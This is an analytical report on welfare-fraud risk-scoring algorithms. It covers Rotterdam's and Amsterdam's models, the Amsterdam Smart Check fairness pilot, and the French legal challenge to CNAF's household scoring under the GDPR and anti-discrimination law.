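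Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* in April 2021. It found that welfare recipients could not properly see how the algorithm contributed to their selection, and that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. Four days later, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten used the SyRI ruling to argue that the council should halt the system. They cited the State's "special responsibility" for new technology, people's ability to contest their profiles, and the risk of discriminatory correlations.

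Members of parliament also asked how Rotterdam's system related to the ruling. Knops answered that the court had not rejected algorithms or profiling in general. He said the audit report and the city's response dealt with the same concerns about transparency and validation. The ruling therefore shaped the argument over Rotterdam's model, but the city decided to pause it after the audit report, and there is no sign that the city considered itself bound by the judgment.

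Later accounts often get the order of events wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the Lighthouse investigation forced Rotterdam to suspend the system. Van Schie and colleagues date the system's end to 2023 in their abstract, although their table gives 2021. The city had paused development of the successor model by late June 2023. The investigation may have influenced that decision, but the city did not give it as the reason.

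The investigation is hard to find in the debate over drafting the AI Act. In July 2023, 150 organisations issued a joint statement on the negotiations, which Human Rights Watch published as *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023). It called for public registration and impact assessments but did not mention Rotterdam, and neither did the amendments that Human Rights Watch and its partners proposed that October. Rotterdam appears after the Act's adoption, in the debate over how to interpret it. CAIDP Europe, an AI policy group, listed the city's algorithms as a case of concern in comments to the Dutch data protection authority on the social-scoring ban.

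### Amsterdam tries to build a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did. Smart Check scored new applications, whereas Rotterdam had scored people already receiving welfare. It used 15 variables, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed to show how each variable affects the score. It also consulted privacy officials, the consulting firm Deloitte and a council representing welfare recipients. The recipients' council opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

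Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* later examined the model. Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and returned totals, so the applicants' records never left the city. The figures for the original model show why it is difficult to say whether a score is fair:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
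| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another, as Lighthouse Reports found when the city adjusted the model. What counts as "wrongly" also depends on staff judgments about which applications merited investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

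Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that did not merit investigation. In tests, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups.

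The city then tested the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now worse off than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project that November. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

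Some of the failure may have been fixable. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent, so the threshold for flagging was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias had reversed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. The pilot showed that a model can pass a bias test before launch and fail once officials use it, although one short pilot cannot establish that a fair model is impossible. Examining training data for bias, as the AI Act requires, would not be enough to prevent such a failure without checks on live results.

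The public record also needs checking. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, marks the system as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, it still listed better accuracy than staff and more equal treatment as advantages, though the pilot had confirmed neither.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting for nationality could leave other biases in place, for instance against migrant women. The adjustment did widen the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, a comparison the city had not made. De Zwart also considered the whole idea illegitimate because it judges people by predictions about their behaviour. But caseworkers make such judgments too, and Amsterdam's tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers,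 a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that abandoning the model meant returning to the caseworkers' process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

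## The French case against CNAF and other challenges

France's national family-benefits fund, CNAF, has used risk scores since 2010 to help the local funds, the CAFs, decide whose benefits to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the practice. The SyRI legislation had failed largely because the State kept its model secret. CNAF published its current model while the French case was under way, so the French judges may have to decide whether an agency is allowed to select people this way even when outsiders can see how it does so, a question the Hague court did not decide.

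### How CNAF calculates a score

CNAF scores every household registered with it once a month. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) reconstructs the method from technical documents and older code that CNAF had released. The calculation uses data about 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, because details of spouses and children count towards a household's score.

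The score estimates the chance that a check would find an overpayment, whatever its cause. The claimants say that the system originally looked for fraud and that most overpayments come from mistakes in people's declarations. CNAF points out that a check can also reveal money that CNAF owes to a family.

To build the model, CNAF uses an annual survey in which inspectors examine 10,500 randomly selected files. For the version it developed in 2018 and used until the end of 2025, it divided the files by whether they had an overpayment of €600 or more over six months. It then analysed 4,360 variables and kept 41 to tell the two groups apart. These concern family, work, income, housing, the history of the file and the social make-up of the municipality. Random selection avoids one problem with Rotterdam's model, which the city trained on people it had already chosen to investigate.

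The model is a logistic regression, which is simpler than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. It gives each variable x a fixed weight b and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the score, between 0 and 1, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A score of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Raising the number e to the power of a variable's weight gives its odds ratio, the factor by which that variable multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, but it does not double the score:

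| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 | 0.95 |

An odds ratio below 1 lowers the score. The ratios multiply together, so a few modestly above 1 can move a household far up the list.

### How the case reached the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net, which leads the case, asked CNAF for its source code in 2022. CNAF refused, but the French commission on access to administrative documents found that the group was entitled to the superseded versions. In March 2023 CNAF handed over the models from 2010 and 2014, with some variables blacked out, and withheld the one then in use.

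In July 2024 the fifteen organisations asked CNAF's director to stop the scoring. They included Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a disability association, an association of social workers and a lawyers' union. The director did not answer, which under French law counted as a refusal from 16 September. The organisations challenged that refusal on 15 October, in case no. 498440.

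Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced. They include the trade union confederation CGT, an association of lone mothers, and the European groups EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. The announcement calls them plaintiffs, but the court papers list them as interveners, who support a case that others have brought.

### Whether scoring everyone is proportionate

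The claimants first argue that CNAF processes too much data about too many people when it could find overpayments in less intrusive ways. For example, the model needs 24 pieces of information to count how many of the last 12 months a couple have worked. The claimants say this violates Article 8 of the ECHR, the basis for the SyRI ruling, as well as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR's rule on data minimisation.

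Despite the common ground, the application's Article 8 argument does not cite the SyRI ruling. It relies on CJEU judgments, including one on Latvian drivers' penalty points, and on a 2022 French order against software that filmed and analysed students during exams. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the claimants' brief of 30 January 2026, does not mention SyRI either, or list the ruling among its 30 exhibits. One exhibit is Lighthouse Reports' account of its own investigation into CNAF.

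The claimants almost certainly knew about the Dutch case, since the lead claimant and EDRi had both signed the 2023 amendments to the AI Act that used SyRI as an example. They probably left it out because the Conseil d'État has to follow the CJEU on EU law but can ignore a Dutch district court. The claimants also apply the GDPR directly, which Appelman and colleagues thought the Hague judges could have done.

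Much of this ground depends on how well the score works. CNAF had said that data mining, its name for the scoring, prompted 6 percent of checks but found almost 25 percent of the overpayments. The claimants object that this lumps together visits to people's homes, which are thorough and recover more money, and checks on paper, which are far more numerous. They separate the two, using CNAF's own figures:

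| | On-site checks | Checks on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Share prompted by the score (2021) | 69% | 4% |
| Share of overpayments these found (2021) | 49% | 17% |
| Score-based checks that found an overpayment (2019) | 60.2% | 26% |
| Comparison (2019) | 55% for all on-site checks | 47% for annual checks of declared income |

The claimants' criticism of the score has some merit for on-site checks. The figures imply that visits prompted by the score recovered about €1,630 on average, against roughly €3,680 for other visits. The score did better in paper-based checks than the claimants allow, with about €460 recovered per check, against about €100 for other paper-based checks.

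Neither comparison shows whether CNAF could do without the score. In its note on the new model, CNAF (2026) explains that the CAFs also choose files when their software or a case manager detects an inconsistency, or when a partner organisation reports one. These checks start from a specific reason for doubt, so they should often find errors, but there may not be enough of them to replace the checks selected by score. A better test would compare the score with random selection, and CNAF's annual survey of random files could supply the figures.

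It is also unclear who has to prove what. The Hague court held that a State need not show beforehand that an instrument works. The French claimants argue that the GDPR requires CNAF to prove that its processing is necessary. They cite the CJEU's rule that processing is not necessary if less intrusive means would work just as well.

As a fallback they argue that no law authorises the scoring at all. The Hague judges had left the equivalent question open.

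### Whether the score is itself a decision

The second ground is Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Hague court avoided. In December 2023 the CJEU interpreted it in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts but does not grant or refuse loans itself. The court held that calculating the score is already an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This closed a gap, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 might never apply. The bank could say that a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number.

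Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the claimants say that CNAF's score is such a decision. Software calculates the score without human judgment, and files above a certain score go onto a list for inspectors, who have targets for how many of these files to check.

CNAF replies that only an inspector can decide to open a check, that inspectors do not see the scores directly, and that a decision must be an administrative act. The last argument looks weak after SCHUFA, since a credit score is not an administrative act either. The first two are more serious, because Article 22 is meant to distinguish decisions that people make from those that machines make for them.

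The best evidence against CNAF comes from its own AI ethics committee. The claimants' January brief quotes the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, which record that inspectors' tools rank files by descending score and that inspectors therefore almost always check the top 1 percent. The score seems decisive in practice for those households. It is less clear that it decides anything for households further down the list, although CNAF scores them too.

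The claimants also argue that if the score has no significant effect on who gets checked, it is useless and so cannot be necessary. But a score could improve the order in which inspectors look at files without deciding the outcome of any one of them.

Even a decisive score falls under Article 22 only if the resulting check affects people significantly enough. Many checks lead to no change, unlike a bank's refusal to give someone a loan. The claimants do not use the SyRI ruling in their arguments on Article 22, though it could have helped them. The Hague court found that a risk report significantly affected private life even if no investigation followed.

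If Article 22 applies, CNAF needs an exception. The beneficiaries have not consented and have no contract with it, so the only exception left is national legislation that permits the decision and provides safeguards. French law allows some automated administrative decisions, but the claimants argue that this permission does not cover a score and, in any case, excludes decisions that use sensitive data. The 2014 model used receipt of the adult disability allowance, which reveals information about a person's health.

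The claimants have asked the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the CJEU if it has any doubt. One proposed question is whether a welfare score falls under Article 22 when passing a threshold puts someone on a list for checks. Another is whether scoring nearly half the French population is disproportionate. Unlike the Hague judgment, the CJEU's answers would bind courts throughout the EU.

### Discrimination and the ombudsman's opinion

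The Hague judges saw a risk of discrimination but could not assess it. The French claimants have far more evidence and can rely on a broader law. The French anti-discrimination law of 2008 covers grounds such as sex, origin, disability and family situation. It also protects people from worse treatment because of "particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation", so poverty can count as a protected characteristic.

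The claimants base their indirect discrimination argument on an October 2025 CNAF study that compares the 5 percent of households with the highest scores to all beneficiaries in 2024. The study covers both the model CNAF was then using and its replacement. Lone parents, especially lone mothers, are overrepresented among the high scores, as are the unemployed, families with children, people on the minimum income benefit, and households that include a foreign national.

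CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. The claimants answer that the study covered every beneficiary, so sampling cannot have distorted it. Score-based checks reached only about 1.9 percent of households in 2021, and the claimants think the pattern is very unlikely to disappear in that smaller group. They are probably right, though the gaps could be larger or smaller among the households checked.

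CNAF can still win if the scoring is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It says that its targeting falls more on low-income households "by construction", but less on households with no income at all. It also says that random checks or checks on the largest payments would shift the burden onto other people. The claimants treat the "by construction" statement as an admission. However, heavier targeting of low-income households is roughly what one would expect from any search for overpayments, because a household that receives several means-tested benefits has more that can go wrong than one that receives a flat payment.

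In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's independent ombudsman and equality body, sent the court an opinion. According to La Quadrature du Net, the opinion confirmed that the algorithm seriously discriminates. According to the January brief, the ombudsman also found no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation of protected groups. The opinion does not bind the judges, but it comes from a public body outside the dispute.

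The claimants' bolder argument is that direct discrimination occurs whenever a protected characteristic raises someone's score. CNAF replies that it cannot calculate a family's benefits without knowing who is in it. But, as the claimants point out, using that information to calculate benefits does not put a person at a disadvantage, whereas using it to send an inspector does. In a reply brief of December 2025, La Quadrature du Net also argued that targeting lone parents is direct discrimination by sex. That claim is harder to establish because some lone parents are men.

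### The model CNAF published in January 2026

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model it had just put into use. Five days later, it filed a defence in which it still insisted on secrecy and did not mention the publication.

The new model produces two scores, one for months in which CNAF pre-filled a household's income details and one for months in which it did not, and combines them into a weighted result. Because the odds ratios are public, anyone can see what raises a score. These are some of those to which the claimants object:

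| Characteristic | Odds ratio without pre-filling | Odds ratio with pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |

An income of twice the minimum wage lowers the score, with odds ratios of 0.5 and 0.4. If a household would score 0.05 without any of these characteristics, then a spouse who does not work, a child over 19 and the higher rate of in-work benefit would together multiply its odds by about 5.3, using the ratios in the first column, and raise its score to about 0.22.

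The criteria the claimants object to do not include sex or nationality, though Rotterdam used gender directly. If women and foreign nationals are over-represented among people with high scores, other variables are probably acting as proxies for sex and nationality.

Some of the objections are so broad that they would rule out almost any model for finding overpayments of means-tested benefits. They treat receiving such a benefit as economic vulnerability, and raising a score because of it as direct discrimination. The objections about family situation are narrower. For instance, the score rises whenever a household could be receiving child maintenance, whether or not it has declared any. CNAF would have to explain why that should make a separated parent more suspect, and it may have an answer, since maintenance affects how much benefit the parent is owed.

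The publication also complicates the case because the claimants are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when CNAF was using the 2018 model. They have still not seen that model's code, and asked for it again on 28 January 2026. In case the court rejects their main claims, they have also asked it to rule that the scoring became unlawful when the new model started. French administrative judges have allowed requests of this kind since 2021, so CNAF cannot count on the new model to end the dispute.

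CNAF presents the change as an improvement, calling the algorithm "more transparent" in an April 2026 press kit. The press kit reports €508.8 million of detected fraud for 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. That total includes fraud found by other means, so it is a poor measure of the score's performance. CNAF also says it uses its data to find people missing out on benefits, especially the in-work benefit. The claimants welcome the publication but say transparency is not enough, as Appelman and colleagues had argued about SyRI.

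The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring. No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

### Other challenges

In the minutes of the November 2025 meeting, CNAF (2025) recorded a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe. The committee noted that the Council of Europe had been calling on agencies to abandon such models since 2017, which would require them to choose people at random or justify the targeting very rigorously. Those calls began three years before the SyRI judgment, so the judgment did not prompt them.

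A second French lawsuit looks more like SyRI than the first, although it does not concern scores. On 12 November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a challenge to the exchange of information between welfare agencies and the police. The agencies and police work together in local anti-fraud committees, much as Dutch agencies formed alliances to run SyRI projects. The group says police requests lead to several thousand CAF checks a year, and suspicion is enough to start one. A former inspector told the group that colleagues routinely call police contacts to ask what police files contain about someone. Inspectors may also note the number plates outside a lone parent's home and ask the police who owns the cars.

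The group is challenging both the protocols for these exchanges and the legislation behind them, which lets welfare agencies share any information "useful" for finding fraud. The Hague court left a comparable Dutch power in place when it struck down the SyRI rules, so the ruling offers little support for this challenge.

Outside the EU, Amnesty International has taken part in a challenge to Serbia's Social Welfare Registry, which partly automates decisions about benefits, before the country's Constitutional Court. The French application cites this as evidence of Amnesty's expertise. Serbia is bound by Article 8 of the Convention but not by the GDPR, so a Serbian court could not adopt the French claimants' argument based on SCHUFA as it stands.
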